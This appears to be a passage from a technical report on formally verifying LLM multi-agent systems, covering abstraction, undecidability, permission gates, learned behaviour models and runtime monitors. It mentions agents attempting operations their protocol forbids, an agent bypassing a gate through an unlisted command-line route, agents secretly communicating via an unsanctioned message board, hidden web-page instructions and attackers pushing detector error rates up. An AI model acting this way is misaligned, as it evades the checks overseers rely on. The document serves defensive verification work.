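Two steps count as independent only if neither can enable or prevent the other and both orders lead to the same state. Whether the property holds must also not depend on their order. In the race between withdrawal and deployment, for example, both orders lead to the same state when B is about to deploy, but only one breaks the rule. A checker that ignored the property could drop that order and miss the race. The checker must also not postpone any agent's steps forever.

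### Values that programs only copy or compare

Suppose each approval names a version, as in `approve.v`. The number of versions is unlimited, but the gate only stores them and tests whether two are equal. If the approval record, the gate and the specification each hold one version at a time, a new version either equals one of those three or differs from all of them. A model with four versions can represent both cases at every moment, so it can replace a model with infinitely many.

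Pierre Wolper described this idea, data independence, in 1986. It requires that no process calculates with the values or puts them in order, so it can't be used with a rule such as "deploy only a newer version". It works for the handles that MCP servers return, as long as the number in use at once is limited, but not for text that a language model reads, because any word might affect what the model does next.

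### Files that are trusted or untrusted

Text needs a coarser treatment. Suppose A pastes paragraphs from web pages into a file in R while it works, and removes them before it returns R. The team wants to show that B never deploys the file with outside text still in it. The model can leave out the words and count the outside paragraphs:

```
datatype Content = clean | dirty
channel import, remove
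channel deploy : Content

File(n) = import -> File(n+1)
          [] n > 0  & remove -> File(n-1)
          [] n == 0 & deploy.clean -> File(n)
          [] n > 0  & deploy.dirty -> File(n)
```

The condition before each `&` says when that branch is available. The count has no limit, so this model is still infinite. The abstraction keeps only whether the file is trusted, with no outside paragraphs, or untrusted, with at least one:

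```
Trusted   = import -> Untrusted [] deploy.clean -> Trusted
Untrusted = import -> Untrusted
            [] remove -> (Trusted |~| Untrusted)
            [] deploy.dirty -> Untrusted
```

Whenever a step leads from one real content to another, the abstract model must have the same step between their labels. For example, removing a paragraph from an untrusted file makes the file trusted if that was the only outside paragraph, and leaves it untrusted otherwise. The abstract model therefore needs both outcomes, and the choice between them is internal because no agent controls it.

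The lock on R keeps B out until A has finished, so one round of work is `Team = import -> remove -> deploy?x -> Team`:

| Event | Outside paragraphs in the real file | Abstract file |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | `Trusted` |
| `import` | 1 | `Untrusted` |
| `remove` | 0 | `Trusted` or `Untrusted` |
| `deploy` | always `clean` | `clean` or `dirty` |

The checker reports ⟨import, remove, deploy.dirty⟩, which is a false alarm. The real file had one outside paragraph and A removed it, but the abstract file doesn't record the number of outside paragraphs.

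Changing the branch to `remove -> Trusted` would eliminate the false alarm, but it would also hide a real fault in which A imports two paragraphs and removes one. A sound repair splits `Untrusted` into `One` and `Several`. When the value is `One`, removing a paragraph always leads to `Trusted`, and the check passes. A false alarm still appears if A imports two paragraphs and removes both, and the modeller has to add a value for exactly two paragraphs to eliminate it.

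The building rule ensures that the abstract file simulates the real one, in the sense used earlier for tool servers. So if no run of the abstract file breaks a safety property, no run of the real file does. But the abstract file can be free of deadlock when the real one is not. In the search for A and B, for example, dropping B's position merges the deadlock A1 B1 with A1 B0, where A can still take D. The merged state has a next step, so checking the abstract file misses the deadlock.

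Kim and colleagues prove the same one-way result for properties that must hold in all executions, including properties with time limits, and they too assume runs without deadlocks. Their method removes chosen variables from the description of each agent before the checker generates any states. The best of their three abstractions reduced the case with four voters from 79 million states to 400,000 and could handle six voters, though the number of states still grew about 18-fold with each added voter. Another of the three gave no measurable savings. Kim and colleagues see no easy way to select the variables automatically and suggest asking a domain expert.

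### From a few agents to any number

The modeller can leave the agents out when checking the approval rule. Restriction limits `install` to the gate and D, so the modeller only needs to check the gate and the approval record against an environment that may send any request at any time. If the rule holds in that environment, it holds for any number of agents, whatever they do.

This is a simple case of assume-guarantee reasoning. The modeller checks one component under an assumption about its neighbours, here that they cannot perform `install`, and then checks separately that the neighbours satisfy that assumption. The total work is roughly the sum of two searches instead of their product.

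The assumptions must not be circular. Suppose we check A assuming that B will eventually return D, and check B assuming that A will eventually return R. Both checks pass, yet the agents can still deadlock. Circular assumptions can be acceptable for safety properties, because we can sometimes show step by step that neither agent is the first to break its guarantee.

Deadlock depends on what the agents do, so a model used to check for it has to include them. The modeller then looks for a cutoff, a number *c* such that if a property holds for up to *c* agents, it holds for any number. Lowe's hand proof served this purpose by showing that if there is an attack on a system of any size, there is also one on his small system.

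A cutoff needs a proof, because a system that never deadlocks with a few agents may deadlock with more. Suppose agents share three identical build servers, and each agent needs two, which it acquires one at a time. Two agents never deadlock, because even if each holds one server, the third is free. Three agents deadlock if each holds one. With ten servers, deadlock only becomes possible with ten agents.

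Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi showed in 1995 that when identical processes pass a single token around a ring, checking rings of two to five processes is enough to verify many kinds of property for rings of any size. Agents that take turns in a fixed order could fit this pattern, provided the token carries no data.

Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every family of finite systems with one system of each size, whether a property holds for all the systems in the family. The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it ever halts. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, which follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape.

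The result can be shown by giving each process one cell of a Turing machine's tape. A system of *n* processes can then simulate the machine until it needs more than *n* cells. Each system is finite, so a checker can search it. But "no system in the family ever halts" is true only if the machine never halts, so an algorithm that could check this property for the whole family would solve the halting problem.

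A method that handles any number of processes must therefore fail on some designs or raise false alarms. Clarke, Talupur and Veith (2006) reduce a system with any number of processes to a finite one by environment abstraction, which builds on counter abstraction. In a simple form of counter abstraction, the model records whether each local state has zero, one or several agents in it. With four local states, this gives at most 3⁴ = 81 combinations, however many agents there are.

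### Queues without a limit

Even a small, fixed number of agents gives an infinite model if their queues can grow without limit. *On Communicating Finite-State Machines* (Brand and Zafiropulo, 1983) showed that no general algorithm can answer the usual questions about such systems, such as whether all machines can end up waiting with their queues empty.

The queue replaces the Turing machine's tape. It holds one message for each cell, with a mark on the cell that the machine is reading. A process moves each message from the front to the back, changing only those near the mark, where it applies the machine's rule. One full rotation of the queue carries out one step of the machine, and the process can add messages when the machine needs more tape. According to Herbreteau and Sutre's *Decidable Topologies for Communicating Systems*, a single process that sends to and receives from the same queue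 is enough to simulate the machine.

If each queue is drawn as a line between two processes, an algorithm for reachability exists exactly when the lines form no loop. Two agents with a queue in each direction already form a loop, so this result is little help for agents that reply to one another.

In practice the theorem is often no obstacle, because a client that waits for each result before calling again never has more than one request in transit. Notifications and retries are more of a problem. One remedy is to let the modelled queue lose messages at any time, which makes reachability decidable. A lossy queue can do everything a reliable one can, so a safety property that holds with losses also holds without them. However, the check can raise false alarms that depend on losses that would never happen in the real queue.

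### Permissions that create permissions

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe permissions with an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as an agent, and a column for each object, such as a tool, and each entry lists the subject's rights to the object. Commands test for rights and then change the matrix. Two commands for agents that create helpers could look like this:

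```
command SPAWN(parent, child)
  create subject child
  enter own into (parent, child)
end

command DELEGATE(parent, child, tool)
  if own in (parent, child) and call in (parent, tool)
  then enter call into (child, tool)
end
```

The model has two fixed kinds of right, `own` and `call`. The matrix grows because each `SPAWN` adds a row and a column where later commands can enter more rights.

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can add a given right to a matrix entry that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every set of commands. They encoded a Turing machine's tape in the access matrix. Each subject represents one tape cell, and a right it holds over itself records the cell's symbol. Another right marks the machine's position and internal state, and rights between neighbouring subjects record the order of the cells. When the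 machine needs more tape, a command creates a subject. *Discretionary-Access Control and the Access-Matrix Model* (2006) states that "entering a final state corresponds to the protection system leaking the right."

The theorem covers arbitrary commands, and Harrison and colleagues stress that safety may still be decidable for a particular system. The two commands above, for example, let an agent pass on only authority it already has, so if no agent can call D at the start, none ever can, however many helpers they create. Tripunitara and Li use the same reasoning in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* to show that a right to read cannot leak in a small example. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system, in the same year as the theorem, for which a computer can decide safety in time proportional to the system's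 size.

Forbidding creation also makes the question decidable, because the matrix then has finitely many possible contents. The course slides *Decidability* (2014) class this case as PSPACE-complete, so the known algorithms can still take exponential time. Forbidding deletion instead leaves the question undecidable.

Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects the main theorem. They also question its definition of a leak, which compares the matrix only with its state just before a change. If a person withdraws B's right to deploy and later restores it, the restoration counts as a leak, even though B had the right at the start. A team that checks for leaks should therefore compare with the starting state, as Tripunitara and Li prefer, although whether a leak can occur is also undecidable under that definition.

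### Tools that appear while the system runs

A host can discover a tool that did not exist when the modeller wrote the model. The π-calculus, which Milner, Parrow and Walker introduced in *A Calculus of Mobile Processes, I* (1992), can describe this by passing the new tool's channel name in a message:

```
Server = new tool (offer!tool.0 | tool?x.Run)
Host   = offer?t.t!request.0
```

Here `new tool` creates a name and restricts it to the process in brackets. At first nobody outside the server can use the channel. When the server sends the name on `offer`, the host puts it in place of `t`, and the restriction widens to include the host:

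```
new tool (tool?x.Run | tool!request.0)
```

Milner and colleagues call this scope extrusion. The host can now call the tool, but every other process still cannot. Scope extrusion describes discovery well, as well as what happens when a server gives out a private handle.

Milner and colleagues show that the π-calculus can encode the λ-calculus, a notation in which one can write any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every π-calculus process whether it ever performs a given action. The same is true of CCS if definitions can create parallel copies of themselves without limit. With a fixed number of processes and no data, a CCS model is finite, but a π-calculus model can still be infinite because its processes can keep receiving new names.

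A fixed pool of names solves this when the number of processes is fixed and each remembers a limited number of tools. Processes only copy and compare names, so the argument about versions applies again, and one more name than the processes can hold at once is enough. The modeller can reuse a tool's name only after the tool has disappeared and no agent remembers the name. Otherwise, an agent with an out-of-date plan would reach a different tool in the model, whereas the real call would fail.

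### µACP

Another approach is to design the protocol so that its models stay small. *µACP* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) proposes a message language for agents on small devices, with only four verbs: ping, tell, ask and observe. Each message has a 64-bit header, at most 1,024 bytes of options and a payload of less than 64 kilobytes. Agents have finitely many states, and conversations can be nested only to a limited depth.

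Mallick and Chebolu argue that these four verbs can express every finite-state protocol with limited nesting in FIPA-ACL, an older and much larger language for agents. Their proof shows that each FIPA trace has a counterpart in µACP, but it does not rule out extra traces in the translation. A safe FIPA protocol could therefore become unsafe when translated, so a team would have to check the µACP version directly.

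They modelled the language in TLA+, left out the content of the payloads, and ran TLC with symmetry reduction for three to seven agents, with messages that the network could lose or duplicate. TLC found no violation, and every run took less than 100 seconds. Mallick and Chebolu put the number of states at between one and ten million and fit it with the formula

*S*(*n*) ≈ 5.2 · 10⁴ · 1.80ⁿ.

For three to seven agents, the formula gives only 0.3 to 3.2 million states, so it does not match the stated range well. Growth under the formula is still exponential, though far slower than in the voting model. For twenty agents it predicts about 6.6 billion states. The separate formula for running time, 0.53 · *n*^2.68 seconds, predicts 27 minutes for the same team. To finish in that time, TLC would have to process states over a hundred times faster than it did with seven agents, so at least one of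 the formulas must fail well before twenty agents.

The four verbs probably do less to keep the model small than the limit on states and nesting and the omission of payloads. For example, when µACP translates a FIPA message that asks an agent to forward something, it records the original message type in an option. If the recipient's behaviour depends on that option, the model has to distinguish as many kinds of message as before.

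One of the three properties Mallick and Chebolu checked, that messages to working agents eventually arrive, is a liveness property. They do not say whether they turned off symmetry reduction when checking it. Their verification also excludes options created at run time and agents that deviate arbitrarily from the protocol, so it does not cover an agent that an attacker controls.

### What "no violation within the bound" means

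If a checker explores every run of a model with at most *n* agents, *q* messages in each queue and *d* steps, and finds no violation, then no run of that model within those limits violates the property. This does not mean that longer runs or larger teams are safe, or even that violations in them are unlikely.

A search limited to *d* steps still covers runs of every length if it runs out of new states before reaching step *d*. If the limit stops the search first, it may miss a fault just beyond that point. The deadlock in Xia and colleagues' survey-writing protocol took 97 steps to reach, so a search limited to 50 would probably have missed it.

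When a model limits queue length, the scope of the result depends on how the model handles a full queue. Xia and colleagues' checker treats an overflow as a violation, so a protocol that passes never exceeds the limit, and the result also holds for longer queues. A checker that discards runs exceeding the limit can miss violations in those runs. If the model makes senders wait when a queue is full, the result applies only to real systems in which senders also wait at the same limit.

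Checking a model with one number of agents, however thoroughly, does not verify it for a larger number. The result for seven µACP agents applies to eight only with a cutoff or a separate proof, and Mallick and Chebolu's simulations use up to 10,000 agents.

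## Representing the language model inside an agent

So far A and B have followed fixed routines, but a real agent's next tool call depends on a language model. One objection is that a language model has no usable finite description. Suppose its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its context, the text it can take into account at once, holds 1,000,000 of them. There are then 100,000 to the power of 1,000,000 possible full contexts, which is 10 to the power of 5,000,000, and any of them could lead to a different call. Checkers can explicitly generate at most about 10¹⁰ states.

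Such a description would also go out of date whenever the provider updated the language model or the team edited the prompt. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) points out that even with the same code, prompt and weights, a deployment can comply with a rule in one dialogue and break it in another.

For permission safety, the modeller can avoid the problem by specifying which actions the agent can take and leaving the choice among them open.

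### An agent that may do anything

The unrestricted agent may attempt any action in its alphabet, in any order, or stop. In CSP this is the process `CHAOS`. A related process, `RUN`, never stops:

```
RUN(X)   = [] x : X @ x -> RUN(X)
CHAOS(X) = STOP |~| ([] x : X @ x -> CHAOS(X))
```

The expression `[] x : X @` is an external choice over all the events in the set X. `RUN(X)` always offers all of them. Before each event, `CHAOS(X)` makes an internal choice between stopping for good and offering every event in X. FDR includes both processes, so a script does not need to define them.

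The two have the same traces, namely all finite sequences of events from X, written X*. Any agent whose events all lie in X is therefore a trace refinement of both, whatever language model it contains.

Let G be the gate with everything behind it, and let A be any such agent. They share the events in X. A sequence *s* is a trace of the combined system exactly when G can perform *s* and A can perform *s*↾X, which is *s* without the events outside X. The proof then has four steps:

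1. Every trace of A is in X*, so it is also a trace of `RUN(X)`.
2. If *s* is a trace of G with A, then G can perform *s*, and `RUN(X)` can perform *s*↾X. So *s* is also a trace of G with `RUN(X)`.
3. The checker shows that every trace of G with `RUN(X)` is a trace of `Spec`.
4. So every trace of G with A is a trace of `Spec`.

Step 2 is the general fact that parallel composition preserves refinement. Hiding preserves it too, so the modeller can still hide events that `Spec` does not mention. The same steps work for several agents because the modeller can replace the agents one at a time.

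The proof also covers the unrestricted agent, so if the check fails, at least one possible agent breaks the rule, though perhaps not one the team would ever run. The counterexample then shows that safety depends on the language model's behaviour.

### The deployment rule with an unrestricted B

In the repaired design, B can only send requests, and a gate checks the approval at the moment of effect. With `Off`, `Gate` and `Spec` as defined earlier, the check is:

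```
Server  = Off [| {| deploy, refuse |} |] Gate
Guarded = Server [| {| request |} |] RUN({| request |})

assert Spec [T= Guarded \ {| request, refuse |}
```

The search reaches only four combinations:

| Approval record | Gate | `Spec` | Possible events |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Off` | idle | `No` | approve, withdraw, request |
| `On` | idle | `Yes` | approve, withdraw, request |
| `Off` | has a request | `No` | approve, withdraw, refuse |
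| `On` | has a request | `Yes` | approve, withdraw, deploy |

A deployment is possible only in the last row, where `Spec` allows it. The result still holds if the team changes B's language model or prompt, or if B reads a web page with hidden instructions, because none of these adds an event to B's alphabet.

In the original design, B asked about the approval and then deployed by itself. If `RUN` replaces that B, the design fails, and the counterexample is the single event ⟨deploy⟩. The earlier model assumed that B would always ask first, which a language model is not guaranteed to do.

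### Why the same proof fails for deadlock

The design in which both agents take R before D passed the deadlock check, but it can deadlock if we replace A with `CHAOS({| take.a, release.a |})` and leave B unchanged. After ⟨take.a.r⟩, A can silently choose to stop. B is then waiting for R, the lock on R accepts only a release from A, and no process is requesting D, so no process can take a step.

The refinement argument is still valid here because `CHAOS(X)` allows every failure an agent over X could have. These include the failures of an agent that will call only one tool, since a process that can refuse everything can also refuse any smaller set. If the system were deadlock-free with `CHAOS(X)`, it would be deadlock-free with any agent over X. But it deadlocks with `CHAOS(X)`, so this check doesn't show whether it would deadlock with the real A.

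Using `RUN` would give a false pass. An agent that always offers every event can always return the tool it holds, so the system never deadlocks, even though the original A and B deadlock on the same locks.

The asymmetry arises because a gate can refuse a call but cannot force an agent to make one. Permission safety requires only refusals. Freedom from deadlock also requires A to return R, and no component outside A can do that unless the lock can take R back.

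One remedy is to assume more about the agent:

```
Idle(i) = take.i.r -> HasR(i)
HasR(i) = release.i.r -> Idle(i)
          |~| take.i.d -> release.i.d -> release.i.r -> Idle(i)
```

This agent always takes R first and never stops while it holds a tool, but the internal choice leaves open whether a job needs D. Two such agents cannot deadlock, because only the agent holding R can request D.

A language model cannot guarantee this behaviour, but the host program around it can. The host can take R before it gives the language model a job, and return R when the language model finishes, fails or exceeds its budget. The assumption then concerns ordinary code, which the team can test and review. The assumption still fails if the machine running the host crashes.

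The other remedy is a lock that frees itself after a time limit:

```
channel expire : Tool

Lease(t)  = take?i!t -> Held(t,i) [] release?i!t -> Lease(t)
Held(t,i) = release?j!t -> (if j == i then Lease(t) else Held(t,i))
            [] expire.t -> Lease(t)
```

The lock performs `expire` without any agent taking part. It also accepts and ignores a release from an agent whose time has run out, because otherwise that agent would get stuck trying to return a tool it no longer has. With these locks, an unrestricted A and the ordinary B never deadlock, because when B wants a tool, it takes the tool if it is free, and otherwise the lock can expire. Since the deadlock check uses `CHAOS`, it covers every agent A with the same alphabet.

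The model has no clock, so `expire` can happen at any moment, and the result holds for a time limit of any length. AgentiCraft represents time limits more explicitly, with a timeout operator that transfers control to a second process when the first performs no event within a given duration.

As with any time limit, the server still has to check that each write comes from the current lock holder, and B can starve unless the lock serves requests in order.

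### When the alphabet is incomplete

These proofs cover only agents whose events all lie in X, and a team can easily leave an event out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. A team checking a model in which those agents shared no events would have wrongly concluded that they could not communicate.

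An unlisted channel between agents doesn't by itself break the deployment rule. If A and B secretly exchange messages, the pair still performs only events in A's or B's alphabet when viewed from outside. Two unrestricted agents can already perform those events in every order, so B still cannot deploy without an approval. However, the channel makes any claim that A cannot influence B false. It also undermines any rule that depends on who asked for a deployment, because A can ask through the channel without leaving a record.

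An unlisted route to a tool, such as a command line on the live servers, breaks the rule. Step 2 of the proof assumed that G takes part in every event the agent performs, but G takes no part in a call that bypasses it. The checker cannot find this fault because it examines only the listed events.

An agent's tool list is a poor source for its alphabet, the set of actions it can take in the formal model. It is safer to derive the alphabet from the agent's credentials, network access and shared storage, and then to block every action the formal model leaves out. The proof then depends on the sandbox enforcing those blocks. This is still a strong assumption, but it does not change with each new language model.

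### Permitted calls that do harm

Suppose a person approves version 7 for the staging server, and B deploys version 7 to the live server. If the event records only the version, as in `deploy.7`, the violation does not appear in the model. The event has to include every argument that the permission depends on, as in `deploy.7.staging`. The gate only compares these values, so the model stays finite for the same reason given earlier for versions.

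Free-text arguments are harder to check. Gaire and colleagues describe safety failures in which an MCP system follows well-formed instructions but still does damage, for example because the language model supplied the wrong parameters. A gate can check that a database command comes from an authorised agent, but it may need to interpret the command to tell a routine update from the deletion of every customer record.

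Teams often use a classifier for this, but classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a gate stops an email if either of two detectors finds personal data in it, and each detector misses 5% of such emails. If the misses are independent, only 0.25% of these emails get past both detectors, but if both detectors miss the same emails, 5% do. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper bounds on the probability of violating a policy written in the logic language Datalog. These bounds hold however the detectors' errors are correlated. They still depend on the error rates used to compute them, and an attacker who controls the wording of the email may be able to push a detector's error rate far above 5%.

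### Learning an automaton by asking questions

A team cannot use the unrestricted agent to determine how often a lock will expire or whether A tends to return its tools. That requires a model of how the agent actually behaves, such as an automaton learned from the agent.

Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, published in 1987, involves a learner and a teacher. A membership query asks whether a given sequence of events belongs to the behaviour. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. As *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes it, the learner repeats a short loop:

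1. It uses membership queries to build an automaton. Two sequences lead to the same state if no continuation tried so far distinguishes them.
2. It asks whether this automaton is correct, and stops if it is.
3. Otherwise it gets a counterexample, uses it to refine the automaton, and starts again.

For the original A, the loop would end with the four positions from the deadlock search and one more state for sequences that A cannot perform.

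The algorithm needs both kinds of query. Lecture notes from the University of Warsaw explain that membership queries alone can never identify the correct automaton, because infinitely many automata agree with any finite set of answers. But nobody can answer an equivalence query about a language model. In practice, according to *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025), systematic testing replaces it. Suppose A normally takes R first but tries D first after a server has returned `busy` twenty times in a row. Tests of up to ten calls would never reveal this, so the learned automaton would always take R first and would pass a deadlock check.

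Membership queries are also unreliable if the agent chooses at random. If A does something in 1% of runs, a hundred runs will miss it more than a third of the time, and the learner will then record that A never does it.

The time L* takes is a further obstacle. It may need a number of membership queries proportional to *k·m·n²*, where *k* is the number of events in the alphabet, *m* is the length of the longest counterexample, and *n* is the number of states in the automaton. With *k* = 10, *m* = 20 and *n* = 20, that product is 80,000. At half a minute per agent run, the queries would take about four weeks, and a new version of the language model could make the result obsolete. L* often needs far fewer queries than this bound, but the estimate also assumes that one run per query is enough.

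Learning also doesn't help when the alphabet is incomplete. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* assumes that the learner knows the alphabet, so L* would not have discovered the message board.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids equivalence queries by restricting the agent. Its method starts from a finite model of the environment and asks the language model for an action in each state it reaches. It adds only the states that action can lead to, and passes the resulting model to the model checker Storm. For A in the running example, that would take at most ten questions.

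The result is exact, but only for a language model that receives only the current state as input and always gives the same answer for that state. The method ensures the answer is repeatable by fixing the random seed. An ordinary agent also receives its conversation history, so its decision in the state "A holds R" may depend on a file it read twenty calls earlier.

### Learning an automaton from logs

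Most teams already have logs and don't need to collect anything extra, but logs contain only what the agent did. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) starts from Mark Gold's classical result that such positive examples cannot in general identify the automaton that produced them. For example, the same logs fit both an automaton that accepts only the logged runs and one that accepts every sequence of actions.

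Cho and colleagues therefore settle for a simpler automaton that tracks only the agent's last action, with one state for each kind of action plus a starting state. Across twelve public datasets, the automata had 7 to 43 states and took less than a second to build. They followed nearly every step of new runs from the same datasets, and on the datasets tested for this, they rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose steps had been shuffled.

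On tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a single automaton built from the runs of four language models could follow all four completely. Cho and colleagues infer that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of actions more than the choice of language model does. This is encouraging for a team that plans to switch models, but the result covers only which actions can follow which, on one set of tasks.

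An automaton that remembers only the last action cannot represent an approval. Suppose the logs contain these two runs:

- ⟨approve, read, deploy⟩
- ⟨approve, withdraw, read, hold⟩

Both runs pass through the state for `read`, after which the automaton allows `deploy` or `hold`. It therefore accepts ⟨approve, withdraw, read, deploy⟩, a violation that appears in neither run.

The automaton can also omit violations that did happen. Cho and colleagues remove one-off digressions by deleting any step between two actions that occurs only once in the logs, unless it is the only way to continue. An unapproved deployment that happened only once could therefore be missing from the automaton.

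They also calculate how many runs are enough to see every step. If there are *r* possible steps and each occurs in at least a share *p* of runs, then

*N* ≥ (1/*p*) · ln(*r*/δ)

independent runs will include them all with probability at least 1 − δ. For a coding agent with 51 steps, *p* = 1% and δ = 5%, that gives 693 runs. If the rarest step occurs in one run in 10,000, it gives about 69,000.

The automata are more useful for prediction. Features computed from them distinguished failing runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen failing run got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one up to 94% of the time.

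In *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) merge only 2 to 10 successful runs into a graph and keep the states that every successful path must pass through. In a test with three training runs, the method correctly classified all 25 remaining runs of a code-editor task as passes or failures. But it accepts any extra steps between the required states, so an agent could make an unpermitted call and still pass.

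### Fitting a Markov chain

A Markov chain adds a probability to each step. Suppose at each step while A holds R, it continues working with probability 90%, returns R with probability 9%, and stops for good with probability 1%. A then takes an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps per job, and the chance that it eventually stops while still holding R is 10 × 1% = 10%. With several working states, a matrix *Q* of probabilities replaces 0.9, and (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to each state.

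This measures the assumption that the deadlock proof relied on, but small changes in the language model's behavior can greatly affect the result. If a new model stops in 2% of steps and returns R in 8%, the chance of a stranded tool doubles to 20%.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates a model of this kind while the agent runs. A developer defines the states by hand, the software counts how often the agent moves from one to another, and Storm recalculates the chance of success and the expected number of cycles. The proof of concept uses RepairAgent, which fixes bugs. In the paper's illustration, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code in 75% of cases and looks for similar calls in the other 25%.

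AgentGuard uses a Markov decision process, which assigns probabilities to the outcomes of the agent's choices but not to the choices themselves. Its main query, P_max, gives the probability of success if the agent always makes the best choice. Suppose searching leads to a fix 40% of the time and looking for similar calls 80%. P_max is then 80%, but an agent that searches 75% of the time and looks for similar calls 25% of the time, as in the illustration, succeeds only 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50% of the time. Koohestani uses P_max to predict whether RepairAgent will fix a bug, so the prediction is likely to be too optimistic.

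*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; called Pro2Guard in an earlier version) fits an ordinary Markov chain, in which the agent's choices also have probabilities. An expert supplies yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of answers is a state. The chain gives the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the software stops or warns the agent.

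One test of a monitor that estimates an agent's probability of staying safe used household tasks in a simulator, with an agent based on gpt-4o-mini and 30 logged runs per task. Without the monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and 59.38% completed the task. When the monitor stopped the agent whenever that probability fell below 90%, only 2.60% of runs were unsafe, but only 10.42% completed the task. Warning the agent at the same threshold worked better, with 14.07% of runs unsafe and 47.74% completed.

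Thirty runs are too few for a statistical guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the household agent's true probability to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and 100,000 runs. A weaker guarantee for a self-driving system they also tested would take 185 to 1,016 runs. Even with a ten-point margin, an agent certified as 97% likely to stay safe might really be only 87% likely to do so.

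Without a correction, the chain gives probability zero to steps that never appear in the logs. Wang and colleagues therefore add one to the count of every step their rules allow. If a state has three allowed successors and the agent visited it 20 times, a successor it never moved to gets a probability of 1/23, or 4.3%. The true probability could be far lower, or far higher if an attacker writes the next input.

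### When the language model or its inputs change

A fitted chain assumes that the future depends only on the current state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse set of states can break this assumption and that their guarantee does not cover the resulting error.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes two tests to run before relying on a chain. The first compares it with a chain whose next state depends on the last two states instead of only the last one. The second checks whether the time to success follows the predicted distribution, which can reveal that behaviour changes during a run. In seven controlled settings, the fitted chains passed the second test on runs not used for fitting, and their predictions of success within a given number of steps were off by at most 5.3 percentage points. Runs from established benchmarks have not yet been tested.

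The states can also come from the data. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm called Alergia, which arranges the logged runs in a tree and merges points with statistically similar futures. This can preserve relevant history that the last action alone would lose. A language model first sorts the raw actions into categories, so a sorting error can hide an important difference. *ATLAS* used 20 runs per task, and a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs has more than a one-in-three chance of being missed in a sample of that size.

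None of these methods can account for an input unlike those in the logs. ProbGuard's chain is fixed before the agent is deployed, so it keeps the old probabilities if the language model changes. AgentGuard's model adapts, but only after the agent has behaved differently, which is too late if the first change in behavior is an unapproved deployment.

Fitted models are therefore better suited to decisions where a mistake only causes delay. If A returned R within eight minutes in 99% of logged jobs, a ten-minute limit on the lock is reasonable. If a later language model works more slowly, the lock will expire more often and A will have to repeat some jobs, but the gate will still refuse every unapproved deployment.

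## Holding running agents to the checked protocol

A gate can refuse an unapproved deployment whatever B's language model does. The proof that A and B never deadlock, however, holds only if both agents take R before D. The simplest way to tell them this rule is to put it in their prompts, but they may not follow it. Shanghooshabad (2026) makes the same criticism in *FAOPs* of the written procedures that companies give their agents, where often the only limit on which tools a step may use is a comment that the model may ignore.

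Xia and colleagues measured how often agents ignore such advice. In TraceFix, each agent's prompt contained its part of a protocol that had passed the model checker and listed the channels and locks the agent could use. Over 432 runs with gpt-5-mini, the agents still attempted 1,354 operations that the protocol didn't allow them, about three per run. With the weaker gpt-5-nano, they attempted 2,350.

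ZipperGen, Concordat and TraceFix all supplement the prompt with enforcement, and they differ mainly in what picks an agent's next step. In ZipperGen, an ordinary program picks it and calls language models to produce text or values. In Concordat, the language model picks from a list of tools that changes as the work proceeds. In TraceFix, the language model picks freely, and a monitor rejects some of its choices.

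### One description for all the agents

With ZipperGen, the system behind *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, a developer writes a single global workflow, and the software derives a program for each participant. The first example in the paper has four participants, one of whom, the reviewer, is a person. In simplified notation:

```
Planner makes a plan and decides whether it needs review
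if needs_review @ Planner:
    Planner -> Reviewer: plan
    Reviewer writes a critique
    Reviewer -> Orchestrator: critique
else:
    Planner records that nobody reviewed the plan
Planner -> Executor: plan
Executor carries out the plan
Executor -> Orchestrator: result
Orchestrator combines the critique, if any, with the result
```

The mark `@ Planner` makes Planner the owner of the decision, so no other participant can choose the branch. The step from the global workflow to the separate programs is called projection, and its rules are short. A message becomes a send in one program and a receive in another. An action appears only in the program of the participant that performs it. A decision stays with its owner, who also sends the outcome to every other participant that appears in either branch. The rules give these four programs:

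```
Planner:       make the plan
               if it needs review:
                   tell Reviewer and Orchestrator "yes"
                   send the plan to Reviewer
               else:
                   tell Reviewer and Orchestrator "no"
                   record that nobody reviewed it
               send the plan to Executor

Reviewer:      wait for "yes" or "no" from Planner
               if "yes": receive the plan, write a critique,
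                         send it to Orchestrator

Executor:      receive the plan, carry it out,
               send the result to Orchestrator

Orchestrator:  wait for "yes" or "no" from Planner
               if "yes": receive the critique
               receive the result and combine them
```

The "yes" and "no" are control messages, which the developer never wrote. Executor gets none because it does the same thing in both cases.

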